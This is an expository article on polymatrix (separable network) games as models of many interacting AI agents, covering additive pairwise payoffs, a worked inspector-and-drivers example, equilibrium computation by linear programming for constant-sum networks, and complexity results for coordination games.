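# Polymatrix and separable games as models of many interacting AI agents

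## Payoffs that add up over pairs of agents

A polymatrix game, also called a separable network game, is a game-theory model of many agents who interact in pairs. Each agent plays a two-agent game with each of its neighbours in a network. It uses the same strategy in all of these games, and its total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from them. Mathematicians have studied the model since the late 1960s. Computer scientists took it up because it is one of the few models of many self-interested agents in which they can compute, for some kinds of game, which strategies the agents would settle on.

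Programs that bid, negotiate, schedule or play games now often interact with other programs doing the same. A model of many such agents is useful only if we can write it down and solve it. Polymatrix games are always short to write down and sometimes easy to solve, but they make the strong assumption that one agent's effect on another's payoff does not depend on what third agents are doing.

### Agents, actions and equilibrium

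A game consists of a set of agents ("players" in most of the literature), a list of actions for each agent, and a payoff for each agent in every outcome. An outcome consists of one action chosen by each agent. The payoff is a number that measures how well the agent does by its own standard, which could be money, time saved, or the reward signal in a training run.

An agent plays a pure strategy if it picks one action for certain, and a mixed strategy if it picks at random with fixed probabilities. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is the average over the random choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently randomised strategies, one for each agent, where no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium. The result depends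 on allowing mixed strategies, since many games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. The theorem does not show how to find an equilibrium, and an equilibrium may be bad for every agent.

### Why nobody writes out the full table

The simplest way to describe a game is to list every agent's payoff in every outcome. If each of *n* agents has *m* actions, there are *mⁿ* outcomes and the list holds *n* × *mⁿ* numbers. With two actions each, 20 agents need 20,971,520 numbers, and 100 agents need more than 10³², which no computer could store. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) started from this problem in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, because a theory of large multi-agent systems needs descriptions that are compact but still cover many cases.

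A polymatrix game gets its compactness from the pairs. Write *sᵢ* for the action of agent *i*, and *uᵢⱼ*(*sᵢ*, *sⱼ*) for what *i* receives from its game with neighbour *j*. The payoff of agent *i* in the outcome *s* is then

*uᵢ*(*s*) = Σⱼ *uᵢⱼ*(*sᵢ*, *sⱼ*), summed over the neighbours *j* of *i*.

The game between two neighbours is called an edge game, after the edges of the network. It needs two tables of *m*² payoffs, one for each agent. There are at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours, so the whole description takes at most *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² numbers. With two actions per agent, that is 20 × 19 × 4 = 1,520 numbers for 20 agents and 39,600 for 100 agents.

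The same action *sᵢ* appears in every term of the sum. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2014) include this rule in their definition in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, where an agent picks one strategy and plays it in all of its edge games at once. Without this rule, the game would split into unrelated two-agent games, with nothing left to study about the network.

Kearns, Littman and Singh shortened the description of a game in a different way. In their graphical games, an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours, but it can depend on them in any way. For example, an agent might be paid only if two neighbours both deliver. If every agent has two actions, an agent with 10 neighbours needs a table of 2¹¹ = 2,048 numbers in a graphical game and 10 × 4 = 40 numbers in a polymatrix game. Kearns and colleagues point out that any game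 can be written as a graphical game by connecting every agent to every other, but some games are not polymatrix on any graph. Polymatrix games need not be sparse, and according to Deligkas and colleagues, the original definition covered only complete graphs, in which each agent plays all the others.

### An inspector and two drivers

Most of what follows uses one small example. An inspector visits one of two streets, L or R, and two drivers each park on one of them without paying. All three choose their streets at the same time. A driver whose street the inspector visits saves nothing. Otherwise, driver 1 saves 1 on L or 2 on R, and driver 2 saves 1 on either street. The inspector loses the total the drivers save.

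The drivers do not affect each other, so the network has two edges, each joining the inspector to a driver. In each cell below, the inspector's payoff comes first and the driver's second.

| | Driver 1 on L | Driver 1 on R | Driver 2 on L | Driver 2 on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits L | 0, 0 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Inspector visits R | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

These tables hold 16 numbers, while the full list of payoffs for three agents with two actions each holds 24. The saving is small here, but it grows with the size of the game.

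No outcome in pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the inspector is sure to visit L, both drivers park on R, and the inspector would do better to go there instead. The same argument applies with L and R swapped, so the inspector has to randomise. Against driver 1 alone, the inspector would do best to visit L with probability 1/3, and against driver 2 alone, with probability 1/2. But the one-strategy rule requires the inspector to use the same probability against both drivers.

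Whatever the three of them do, their payoffs add up to zero. A polymatrix game is constant-sum if all agents' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, and zero-sum if that total is zero. Each edge in the parking example is also zero-sum by itself, but the definition does not require this. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger game of the same kind, in which several evaders each choose an exit and several inspectors each check one exit within their own jurisdiction. An inspector who catches an evader wins 1, and an evader whose exit nobody checks wins 1, so the total always equals the number of evaders. This total is constant only across the whole network, because the payoffs in the game between one evader and one inspector add up to 1 if the evader picks an exit in that inspector's jurisdiction and to 0 if the evader goes elsewhere.

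The opposite extreme is the coordination polymatrix game, in which the two agents on each edge always receive the same payoff from it. Agents choosing among incompatible message formats would be playing one if both agents in each pair gained equally from a match. Many networks fall between the two extremes. *Social Network Games* (Simon and Apt, 2012) models people choosing among products. A product's value to a person is the total influence of the neighbours who also chose it, minus a threshold for adopting it. This payoff is additive, but influence may run in only one direction, so two neighbours need not gain equally from choosing the same product.

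### A test for additivity

Given a table of payoffs, how can one tell whether it comes from a polymatrix game? Fix one agent's action and watch its payoff while two others change theirs. The mixed second difference is

*u*(both others change) − *u*(only the first changes) − *u*(only the second changes) + *u*(neither changes).

Here are the inspector's payoffs, added up from the two edges.

| Driver 1, driver 2 | Inspector visits L | Inspector visits R |
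|---|---|---|
| L, L | 0 | −2 |
| R, L | −2 | −1 |
| L, R | −1 | −1 |
| R, R | −3 | 0 |

Both drivers start on L, and a "change" means moving to R. When the inspector visits L, the mixed second difference is −3 − (−2) − (−1) + 0 = 0. When the inspector visits R, it is 0 − (−1) − (−1) + (−2) = 0. If the inspector lost an extra 1 whenever both drivers escaped, the first sum would be −1.

The zeros would appear in any polymatrix game, whatever the payoff numbers. The first neighbour's contribution after its change is added once and subtracted once, and so is its contribution before the change. The second neighbour's contributions cancel in the same way, and so does everything received from the rest of the network.

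Conversely, suppose the difference is zero for every two other agents, every pair of changes and every setting of everybody else. Then a change by one of those agents shifts the payoff by the same amount whatever the rest of them do, so the whole payoff can be rebuilt from a single outcome by adding the shifts one agent at a time. A payoff therefore passes the test exactly when it splits into pairs. The test doesn't limit how an agent's own action combines with a neighbour's. For example, whether the inspector's visit matters to a driver depends on where that driver parked, but the game is still additive.

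Someone who measures payoffs by running the agents can measure far fewer outcomes if the payoffs are additive. Suppose there are 20 agents with two actions each, and one outcome is chosen as the reference. There are 20 outcomes in which a single agent departs from the reference and 190 in which two agents do. If the payoffs are additive and the measurements are free of noise, these 210 outcomes and the reference determine the other million or so. If the payoffs are not additive, the predictions can be wrong. The 211 measurements can partly test additivity, because they show whether the effects of any two agents on a third add up while the third and all the others keep to their reference actions. Testing whether the effects still add up when the third agent changes its own action, or when more agents depart, requires outcomes with three or more departures. In the parking game, with everyone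 on L as the reference, the first of the two sums above needs only outcomes with at most two departures, while the second needs the outcome in which all three agents depart.

Additivity also simplifies the mathematics of mixed strategies. Let *a* be the probability that driver 1 parks on R and *b* the probability that driver 2 does. The inspector's average payoff is then −2*a* − *b* from visiting L and −(1 − *a*) − (1 − *b*) from visiting R. Both are linear in the drivers' probabilities. The extra loss for a double escape would have added a term in the product *ab*, and with more agents a general game can involve products of many probabilities. These products never arise in a polymatrix game, so one matrix can hold the whole game. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) gives the general form, which stacks all the agents' mixed strategies into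 one vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix built from the edge tables. The result lists each agent's loss from each action. Additivity also means that coordination between the drivers doesn't affect the inspector's average loss from each street if *a* and *b* stay the same, as they would if the drivers shared one coin flip instead of each flipping their own.

### Looser kinds of equilibrium, and learning

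An approximate equilibrium is often enough. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, agents choose their strategies independently and none can gain more than ε by changing its own. The size of ε is hard to interpret unless payoffs share a common scale, and in a network an agent with many neighbours adds up more payoffs and so has more to gain. Deligkas and colleagues therefore rescale each agent's total payoff to run from 0 to 1. They don't rescale each edge game separately, because that would change how much one neighbour matters to an agent compared with another. On their scale, an ε of 0.1 means that no agent can gain more than a tenth of the range between its lowest and highest possible totals.

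The other way to loosen the definition is to drop the requirement that agents randomize independently. Suppose a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each agent what to do, as a traffic light does at a crossing. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by doing something else after hearing its instruction. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing its instruction. The second condition is weaker because an agent can't use its instruction to decide whether to deviate. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both conditions.

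Coarse correlated equilibrium matters because of its connection to learning. Suppose the parking game repeats for 100 days, and both drivers park on R on 60 of them and on L on the other 40. An inspector who always visited R would have lost 2 on each of the 40 days, for a total of 80, while one who always visited L would have lost 180. If the actual inspector lost 110, they did worse than the best fixed action in hindsight by 30, or 0.3 a day. This difference is the inspector's regret. A no-regret learning method chooses actions so that average regret shrinks to zero as play goes on, whatever the others do. Several simple methods achieve this, and they don't require knowledge of anyone else's payoffs.

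If all the agents learn in this way, the frequencies of their joint actions form a distribution. No agent would have done better with one fixed action, up to an error that shrinks with time. This is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium, so no-regret learners always approach the set of these equilibria. In most games that set is large and includes some strange equilibria, so knowing that the agents approach it does little to predict what they will do. Cai and colleagues show that in zero-sum polymatrix games, by contrast, the agents' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

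### Problems with guaranteed solutions

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Their best-known label for intractable problems, NP-hard, does not suit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, because a solution always exists and a proposed one is easy to check. Such problems cannot be NP-hard unless NP and co-NP, two classes that most researchers believe to be different, are the same (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020, *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*). Theorists classify these problems by why a solution must exist.

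Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution because a line with a beginning has an end. Suppose a vast set of points is joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. Given a point where a line starts, the problem is to find another point where a line starts or stops. Such a point must exist, but the number of points is exponential in the length of the description, and nobody knows a method that is always much quicker than following the arrows. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to PPAD and that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class.

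PLS (polynomial local search) is a class of problems in which a rule suggests a new candidate solution from any current one, and the task is to find a candidate that the suggestion does not improve. Such a candidate always exists because there are finitely many candidates, so improvement cannot continue forever. Reaching one by following the suggestions may take exponentially many steps.

CLS, for continuous local search, covers problems that have both features. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, who defined the class, conjectured that it was smaller than the overlap of PPAD and PLS. Fearnley and colleagues proved that CLS equals the overlap, and that both equal the class of problems that gradient descent solves on a bounded region. Gradient descent, the main optimization method in machine learning, repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction. The evidence that the overlap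 is hard is indirect but strong. If there were a fast method for every problem in the overlap, then given an instance of one of the hardest problems in PPAD and an instance of one of the hardest in PLS, we could always quickly solve at least one of the two.

Polymatrix games vary widely in how hard they are to solve. *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* (Cai and Daskalakis, 2011) places zero-sum polymatrix games among the tractable problems, coordination games in the overlap of PPAD and PLS, and unrestricted games among the hardest problems in PPAD. A polymatrix game can be hard to solve even when its description is short and each agent has few neighbours. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) proves that polymatrix games between two opposed teams are PPAD-hard when each agent has two actions and at most three neighbours.

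### Where the ideas came from

The name "polymatrix" appears in the title of a paper by Janovskaja (1968), *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games*. (English texts usually spell the surname Yanovskaya.) Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but does not show how to find one. Howson (1972), in *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games*, gave a constructive proof that follows a path to an equilibrium, generalising a technique from optimisation.

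In papers from 1987 and 1998, Bregman and Fokin reduced the zero-sum case to linear programming, which means maximizing or minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints, a task computers do well. Cai and Daskalakis report that these linear programs were exponentially large and needed a special technique that adds variables only as the calculation needs them. According to the short history in *The Polymatrix Gap Conjecture*, Govindan and Wilson computed equilibria of arbitrary games in 2004 by approximating each game with a sequence of polymatrix games.

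The graph became prominent with a 2001 paper by Kearns, Littman and Singh, who borrowed the idea from Bayesian networks, a compact way to describe the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. Their algorithm finds approximate equilibria when the graph is a tree, by passing messages between neighbours. Later researchers combined this approach with polymatrix games, which now usually come with a graph showing who plays whom.

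### What a solvable model is good for

Polymatrix games appeal to people who study many AI agents partly because they are quick to generate at any size, which makes them useful for testing new methods of computing equilibria on large games. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) uses them in its experiments with larger numbers of agents because of their graph structure. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) generates them at random on four kinds of network: dense random graphs, sparse random graphs, three tight clusters with a few links between them, and points on a map joined to their three nearest neighbours. Both papers use polymatrix games for convenience, so their use is not evidence that the payoffs of real agents add up over pairs.

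A more important reason is that guarantees that hold for two agents tend to fail for three, as poker programs show. A strong program computes a complete strategy in advance, then refines it during play for the situation it has reached. In two-player zero-sum games, a theorem ensures that careful refinement never makes the program more exploitable. The proof relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. It fails with three players because one opponent can gain at another's expense while the program's own total stays the same. Pluribus, a program that plays six-player poker at a superhuman level, refines its strategy without any such guarantee. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, proved the first such guarantee for independent players, but it requires the program to compute a bound after each refinement and discard the refinement if the bound is too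 high. People who want to vouch for a group of agents before it runs would like conditions on the game itself under which the two-player theorems still hold.

An equilibrium also serves as a forecast of where self-interested agents will end up, but it is only as reliable as the agents' ability to get there. If every known method of finding an equilibrium takes exponentially long on some games, there is little reason to expect a large group of learning programs to reach one in those games within any useful time. Cai and Daskalakis therefore ask whether anyone can efficiently compute the equilibria of a class of games with many players, and whether simple learning rules lead to them when each agent acts on its own.

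## The minmax theorem for competitive networks

A computer can find a Nash equilibrium of any constant-sum polymatrix game in polynomial time, whatever the shape of the network. This result generalises the minmax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two players whose payoffs add up to zero. Suppose the inspector in the parking game faces driver 1 alone. If the inspector visits L with probability 1/3, driver 1 saves 2/3 on average on either street. If driver 1 parks on L with probability 2/3, the average saving is 2/3 wherever the inspector goes. So 2/3 is both the lowest average saving to which the inspector can hold the driver and the highest that the driver can guarantee. By the minmax theorem, these two amounts are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The strategies that achieve them form a Nash equilibrium, which linear programming can find.

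In a constant-sum polymatrix game, linear programming also finds a Nash equilibrium, and the equilibria form a convex set. This means that if every agent blends its strategies from two equilibria in the same proportion, the result is another equilibrium. This is unusual. For example, if two agents both gain from choosing the same street, both choosing L is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing R. But a blend in which each chooses L with probability 3/4 is not an equilibrium, because each would do better to choose L for certain.

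### From a star to a triangle

In *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) studied networks in which every edge game is zero-sum. They began with a star, where one central agent plays all the others and the outer agents do not play each other. The parking game is a star with the inspector at the centre.

Von Neumann's approach still works on a star because each outer agent plays only against the centre. If the inspector visits L with probability *p*, driver 1 can save the larger of 1 − *p* and 2*p*, and driver 2 the larger of 1 − *p* and *p*. The inspector should choose *p* to minimise the sum of these two maxima. The sum is 2 − 2*p* when *p* is at most 1/3, 1 + *p* between 1/3 and 1/2, and 3*p* above 1/2. Its lowest value is 4/3, at *p* = 1/3.

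The calculation can fail when three agents all play one another. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou give the example of an agent *u* that plays matching pennies against *v* and *w*. In matching pennies, both players show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *v* and *w* also play each other for much higher stakes, in a game that rewards *v* for showing heads. The higher stakes lead *v* to show heads whatever *u* does, so *u* can exploit this and finish with a positive total, although both of its games are fair. If *u* assumed that each opponent would do it as much harm as possible, it would miss this profit.

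Daskalakis and Papadimitriou replaced any network with a two-player game. Each of two representatives picks an agent and an action for that agent. If the two chosen agents are neighbours, each representative receives what its agent would receive from the other. With these payoffs alone, the representatives would favour the agents in the most lucrative positions. To prevent this, they also play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors with the agents' names as the moves. Each name beats one other name and loses to one other, and in the only equilibrium of this side game, both representatives pick every name equally often.

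When the side stake is high enough, both representatives have to represent all the agents almost evenly. The mixed strategies a representative uses for the agents then form an approximate equilibrium of the network. For an odd number *n* of agents, the error is at most 2*n*³*u*²/*M*, where *u* is the largest payoff in any edge table and *M* is the side stake. For the parking game the bound is 216/*M*, so a stake of 21,600 keeps the error to at most 0.01. One more linear program turns a close enough approximation into an exact equilibrium.

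Daskalakis and Papadimitriou learned of Bregman and Fokin's earlier work only after proving their own results. Bregman and Fokin had solved their enormous linear programs through a chain of reductions to simpler ones. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou judged that this was not a polynomial-time algorithm, though they believed that more sophisticated techniques could make it one.

The two-player construction soon became simpler. Ilan Adler pointed out that the side game was unnecessary, because a linear program can directly require each representative to give every agent the same total probability. Cai and Daskalakis called the representatives lawyers, and proved that the constrained program also works when only the total payoff across the network is constant. Ozan Candogan then noticed that the program could be rewritten in terms of the agents' own payoffs, without lawyers. Cai, Candogan and colleagues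 based their 2016 account on this version.

### The linear program

Assume that the agents' payoffs always add up to zero. If they add up to some other constant, we can subtract it from one agent's payoff without changing anyone's incentives. Let *y* be a list of mixed strategies, one for each agent, and let *uᵢ*(*s*, *y*) be agent *i*'s average payoff from action *s* when all the others follow *y*. The program chooses *y* and one number *wᵢ* for each agent so as to

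minimise Σᵢ *wᵢ*, subject to *wᵢ* ≥ *uᵢ*(*s*, *y*) for every agent *i* and every action *s* of that agent.

Each agent's probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. At the minimum, *wᵢ* equals the best-response payoff of agent *i*, which is the most that *i* could get if the others kept to *y*. The program therefore finds strategies that minimize the sum of the best-response payoffs.

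An agent's best-response payoff is never lower than its actual payoff under *y*. The actual payoffs add up to zero, so the best-response payoffs add up to at least zero for every *y*. If they add up to exactly zero, every agent's best-response payoff equals its actual payoff, because none can be lower and make up for one that is higher. No agent can then gain by deviating, so *y* is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, at a Nash equilibrium every agent already receives its best-response payoff, so the sum is zero. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, so the minimum sum is zero, and the strategies that reach it are exactly the equilibria.

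This argument does not use additivity, so it holds for all zero-sum games. Additivity matters because it makes the constraints linear. If the inspector lost extra whenever both drivers escaped, the constraints would include a product of probabilities, and linear programming would no longer apply. Another fast method is unlikely to replace it, because finding equilibria of three-agent zero-sum games is PPAD-complete when the payoffs need not be additive.

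For 100 agents with two actions each, the program has only 200 probabilities, 100 bounds *wᵢ* and 200 constraints linking them. Convexity also follows, because the solutions of a linear program form a convex set.

Anyone can use the same sum to check strategies obtained another way, such as from a training run. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) defines the total gap, for any game, as the sum over all players of the best-response payoff minus the actual payoff. If the total gap is at most ε, the strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. When the actual payoffs add up to zero, the total gap is the sum of the best-response payoffs.

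The method also works approximately when the payoffs are additive but their total varies within a range of width *r*. At the program's solution, the best-response payoffs add up to no more than they would at a Nash equilibrium, where their sum equals the actual total. The actual total at the solution can be at most *r* lower than that, so the total gap is at most *r*. For example, if each visit to R cost the inspector 0.1 in fuel, no agent could gain more than 0.1 by deviating from the program's strategies. Li and Huang's bound for refined poker strategies has a similar term, which never exceeds the width of this range and is zero in constant-sum games.

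### Existence without Nash's theorem

Cai and colleagues remark that it would be surprising if proving a property of a linear program required Nash's theorem, and they give a second proof that avoids it. Their proof uses linear programming duality, but von Neumann's theorem leads to the same result. In a game between two players, each chooses a strategy for every agent in the network, the first choosing *x* and the second *y*. The first player tries to maximize the sum of what each agent would receive if it alone switched from *y* to its strategy in *x*, and the second tries to minimize it.

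If *x* and *y* are the same, nobody switches and the sum is zero. A player who commits to *x* in advance can therefore guarantee no more than zero, since the opponent can copy *x*. In a polymatrix game, the sum is linear in each of *x* and *y* when the other is fixed, so the minmax theorem applies, and some *y* keeps the sum at or below zero against every *x*. Even the best deviations from this *y* add up to no more than zero, so *y* is an equilibrium.

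*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) applies the minmax theorem to the same quantity and identifies what the argument requires. The payoffs must add up to zero, and the payoff from each action must be linear in the joint strategy of all the agents. From these requirements the paper derives a weaker one, the Minty condition. It holds if there is a fixed list of strategies, one for each agent, such that whatever the agents are currently doing, the gains and losses each would get from switching alone to its listed strategy add up to at least zero.

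Cai and colleagues had left open whether the minmax theorem extends to broader classes of games. Anagnostides and colleagues extended the computational part of the result. They found a polynomial-time algorithm for problems that satisfy the Minty condition and used it to compute equilibria of harmonic games with many agents. In a harmonic game, suitably weighted gains and losses from single-agent changes cancel in every outcome, but an agent's payoff doesn't have to be a sum of payoffs from pairwise interactions. The extension loses a guarantee, because under the Minty condition alone the solutions need not form a convex set.

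### Solving the parking game

As before, let *p* be the probability that the inspector visits L, *a* the probability that driver 1 parks on R, and *b* the probability that driver 2 does. On a star the program splits into two problems. The drivers' best-response payoffs depend only on *p*, and their sum is smallest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 4/3. The inspector's best-response payoff depends only on *a* and *b*, and is the larger of −2*a* − *b*, from visiting L, and *a* + *b* − 2, from visiting R.

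Increasing *a* or *b* lowers the inspector's payoff from L and raises the payoff from R, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. This happens when 3*a* + 2*b* = 2. Along that line both payoffs equal −1 − *a*/2, so *a* should be as large as possible, which gives *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 0. The inspector's best-response payoff is then −4/3. This and the drivers' 4/3 sum to zero, which confirms that these strategies are an equilibrium. The equilibrium is unique because each of the two problems has a single solution.

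The inspector therefore visits L with probability 1/3, driver 1 parks on L with probability 1/3, and driver 2 always parks on L. The table shows each agent's average payoff from always choosing one street while the others keep to these strategies.

| Agent | Equilibrium strategy | Payoff from always choosing L | Payoff from always choosing R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | L with probability 1/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
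| Driver 1 | L with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Driver 2 | Always L | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A driver on L escapes with probability 2/3 and saves 1 if he does, for an average of 2/3. On R, either driver escapes with probability 1/3, which is worth an average of 2/3 to driver 1 and 1/3 to driver 2. Each driver therefore saves 2/3 on average in equilibrium. An inspector who always visits L catches driver 2 every time but misses driver 1 with probability 2/3, losing 2 when he does, so he loses 4/3 on average. An inspector who always visits R also loses 4/3 on average, because he always loses 1 to driver 2 and loses 1 to driver 1 with probability 1/3. Any other strategy mixes L and R and earns a weighted average of their payoffs, so no agent can do better by switching.

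The inspector would not be in equilibrium with either driver if only those two played. Driver 2 always parks on L, so against driver 2 alone the inspector would always visit L and lose nothing, instead of losing 2/3. In the full game, an equal extra loss to driver 1 would offset that gain. Against driver 1 alone, the inspector would gain 1/3 by always visiting R, but in the full game this change would also lose 1/3 to driver 2. Someone who audited a single pair of agents could therefore mistake an optimal strategy for a bad one.

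The inspector loses more by having to use one strategy against both drivers. With a separate strategy for each, the inspector would lose 2/3 to driver 1 and 1/2 to driver 2, or 7/6 in all. The actual loss is 4/3, and the extra 1/6 all goes to driver 2, who benefits because the inspector must also guard against driver 1.

### When only the total is constant

Bregman and Fokin also considered games like that of the evaders and inspectors, in which only the total payoff over the whole network is constant. This class looks much larger than the class of games in which every edge is zero-sum. Cai and Daskalakis illustrate it with miners who send gold across the Rocky Mountains by wagon. Each group of thieves controls several passes but can wait at only one. A miner's payoff is the gold that arrives and a group's payoff is the gold it steals, so the payoffs always add up to the amount shipped.

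The simplest case has one miner, one wagon carrying one unit of gold, and two groups of thieves, A and B, who control two passes each. If the wagon uses one of A's passes, the miner and A share one unit between them. If it uses one of B's passes, the miner and A receive nothing from each other.

Cai and Daskalakis proved that every polymatrix game with a constant total can be rewritten so that each edge has its own constant sum and every agent receives the same total payoff as before in every outcome. In the rewritten wagon game, the miner receives one unit from the edge with A at the outset, then loses whatever either group steals. The miner's payoff comes first in each cell below.

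| What happens | Edge with A, original | Edge with A, rewritten | Edge with B, original | Edge with B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagon gets through one of A's passes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A robs the wagon | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Wagon gets through one of B's passes | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B robs the wagon | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |

After the rewriting, the payoffs always sum to 1 on the edge with A and to 0 on the edge with B. The miner's total is still 1 if the gold arrives and 0 if it does not.

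The same bookkeeping works in general because a constant total strongly restricts the payoffs on each edge. If two neighbours *i* and *j* can each switch from a reference action to any other action, the mixed second difference of all agents' total payoff is zero, because the total never changes. Only the edge between *i* and *j* depends on both of their actions, so all the other edges cancel, and the mixed second difference of the sum of the two payoffs on that edge must also be zero. This sum therefore splits into a part that depends only on *i*'s action and a part that depends only on *j*'s.

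The rewriting removes these parts by moving payoffs between an agent's own edges. When *i* leaves its reference action while everyone else stays at theirs, the sums on some of *i*'s edges rise and others fall, but the changes add up to zero because the total over the network is constant. Whenever *i* plays the new action, the rewriting subtracts each change from *i*'s payoff on the corresponding edge, which leaves *i*'s total payoff the same. After these corrections for every action of every agent, each edge has a constant sum. For the wagon, moving from one of A's passes to one of B's lowers the sum on the edge with A by 1 and raises the sum on the edge with B by 1, so one unit of the miner's payoff moves from the edge with B to the edge with A.

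The theorem means that Bregman and Fokin's larger class contains essentially the same games written in new ways. It also means that a constant total is a strong assumption, because agents that trade in pairs can satisfy it only if each pair's trades, after such corrections, are purely competitive.

Cai and colleagues found a quick way to test whether a polymatrix game has a constant total without checking every outcome. When one agent switches from one action to another, only the payoffs on its own edges change, and the change on each edge depends only on what that neighbour is doing. The test can therefore find the largest possible rise in the total by choosing each neighbour's action separately. The total is constant exactly when this largest rise is zero for every agent and every switch. With 100 agents and two actions each, there are 200 switches to check.

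### Guarantees that do not carry over

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player receives the same payoff in every equilibrium. Cai and colleagues show that this fails with three agents in a row, *a*, *b* and *c*, where each neighbouring pair plays matching pennies. Each agent wins 1 from the next if their coins match and loses 1 to it if they differ, but *a* can only show heads. In one equilibrium, *b* shows tails and *c* shows heads, so *a* loses 1, *b* breaks even and *c* wins 1. In another, *c* still shows heads but *b* flips a fair coin, and all three average zero.

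Agent *b* breaks even with either coin, and its choice determines only how much passes from *a* to *c*. Equilibrium therefore doesn't determine what *a* and *c* receive. Cai and Daskalakis note that this can happen only with exact ties of this kind, and that each agent's equilibrium payoff is unique if the game is non-degenerate or someone perturbs its payoffs slightly.

Two players in a zero-sum game can also compute equilibria separately and still be in equilibrium when they play each other, even if they found different ones. Three agents can't rely on this. Suppose they form a triangle, and each wins 1 from the next agent by matching it and loses 1 to it by failing to match. All heads is an equilibrium and so is all tails, and everyone breaks even in both. But if one agent computed the second equilibrium and shows tails while the others show heads, the agent trying to match it loses 2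 and could win 2 by switching to tails. The equilibria form a convex set, but agents can't freely combine strategies from different ones. Three programs trained separately could therefore each learn an equilibrium strategy and still not be in equilibrium together.

The most serious loss for anyone deploying an agent among strangers is protection against opponents who behave unexpectedly. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also a max-min strategy, meaning it maximizes the player's worst-case payoff. Driver 2's equilibrium strategy in the parking game does not. It saves 2/3 on average, but nothing against an inspector who always visits L. By flipping a coin, driver 2 would save 1/2 whatever the inspector did.

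The inspector could make this switch without lowering its own payoff. Against the drivers' equilibrium strategies, an inspector who always visits L still loses 4/3, but driver 2's payoff falls by 2/3 and driver 1's rises by 2/3. Li and Huang use a three-player game with the same pattern, in which one player changes its action without affecting its own payoff, one opponent loses 1 and the other gains 1. They found that a test of whether each opponent can now get more than it was promised flags the opponent who gains but not the one who loses. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, conclude that equilibrium strategies in constant-sum polymatrix games do not in general limit losses against new opponents. In their Offense-Defense game, an agent loses on two edges at once.

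The inspector, unlike driver 2, is fully protected, because visiting L with probability 1/3 limits the average loss to 4/3 whatever the drivers do. Each driver plays only against the inspector, so a driver's best strategy is also the one that hurts the inspector most, and the equilibrium already accounts for it. But the inspector also plays against driver 1, so driver 2 is safe only as long as driver 1 keeps drawing the inspector to R.

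## What is hard to compute when agents coordinate or form teams

The linear program that solves constant-sum networks stops working once some neighbours can gain together, because the total payoff then depends on what the agents do. Agents that share a message format, a schedule or a road usually can gain together. If every pair of neighbours shares its interests, the agents can reach a stable outcome by taking turns to improve their own payoffs, although the outcome may be poor. If some pairs cooperate and others compete, probably no method can quickly find even an approximate equilibrium on all such networks.

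### Networks in which every pair gains together

In a coordination polymatrix game, the two agents joined by an edge always receive the same payoff from it. The potential is the sum of these shared payoffs, counting each edge once. When one agent changes its action, only the payoffs on its own edges change, and the agent's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs on those edges. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the agent's payoff.

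If the agents take turns and each changes its action only when it gains, every change raises the potential. The changes must therefore stop, as in any PLS problem. They stop at a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, where no agent can gain by changing its action alone. Competitive networks such as the parking game may have no such equilibrium.

Cai and Daskalakis bounded the number of changes for agents that ignore gains smaller than ε. Suppose there are *n* agents with at most *d* neighbours each, and every payoff on an edge lies between −*u* and *u*. There are at most *nd*/2 edges, so the potential stays between −*ndu*/2 and *ndu*/2. Each change raises the potential by at least ε, so there are at most *ndu*/ε changes. For 100 agents with ten neighbours each, payoffs between −1 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, the bound is 10,000 changes.

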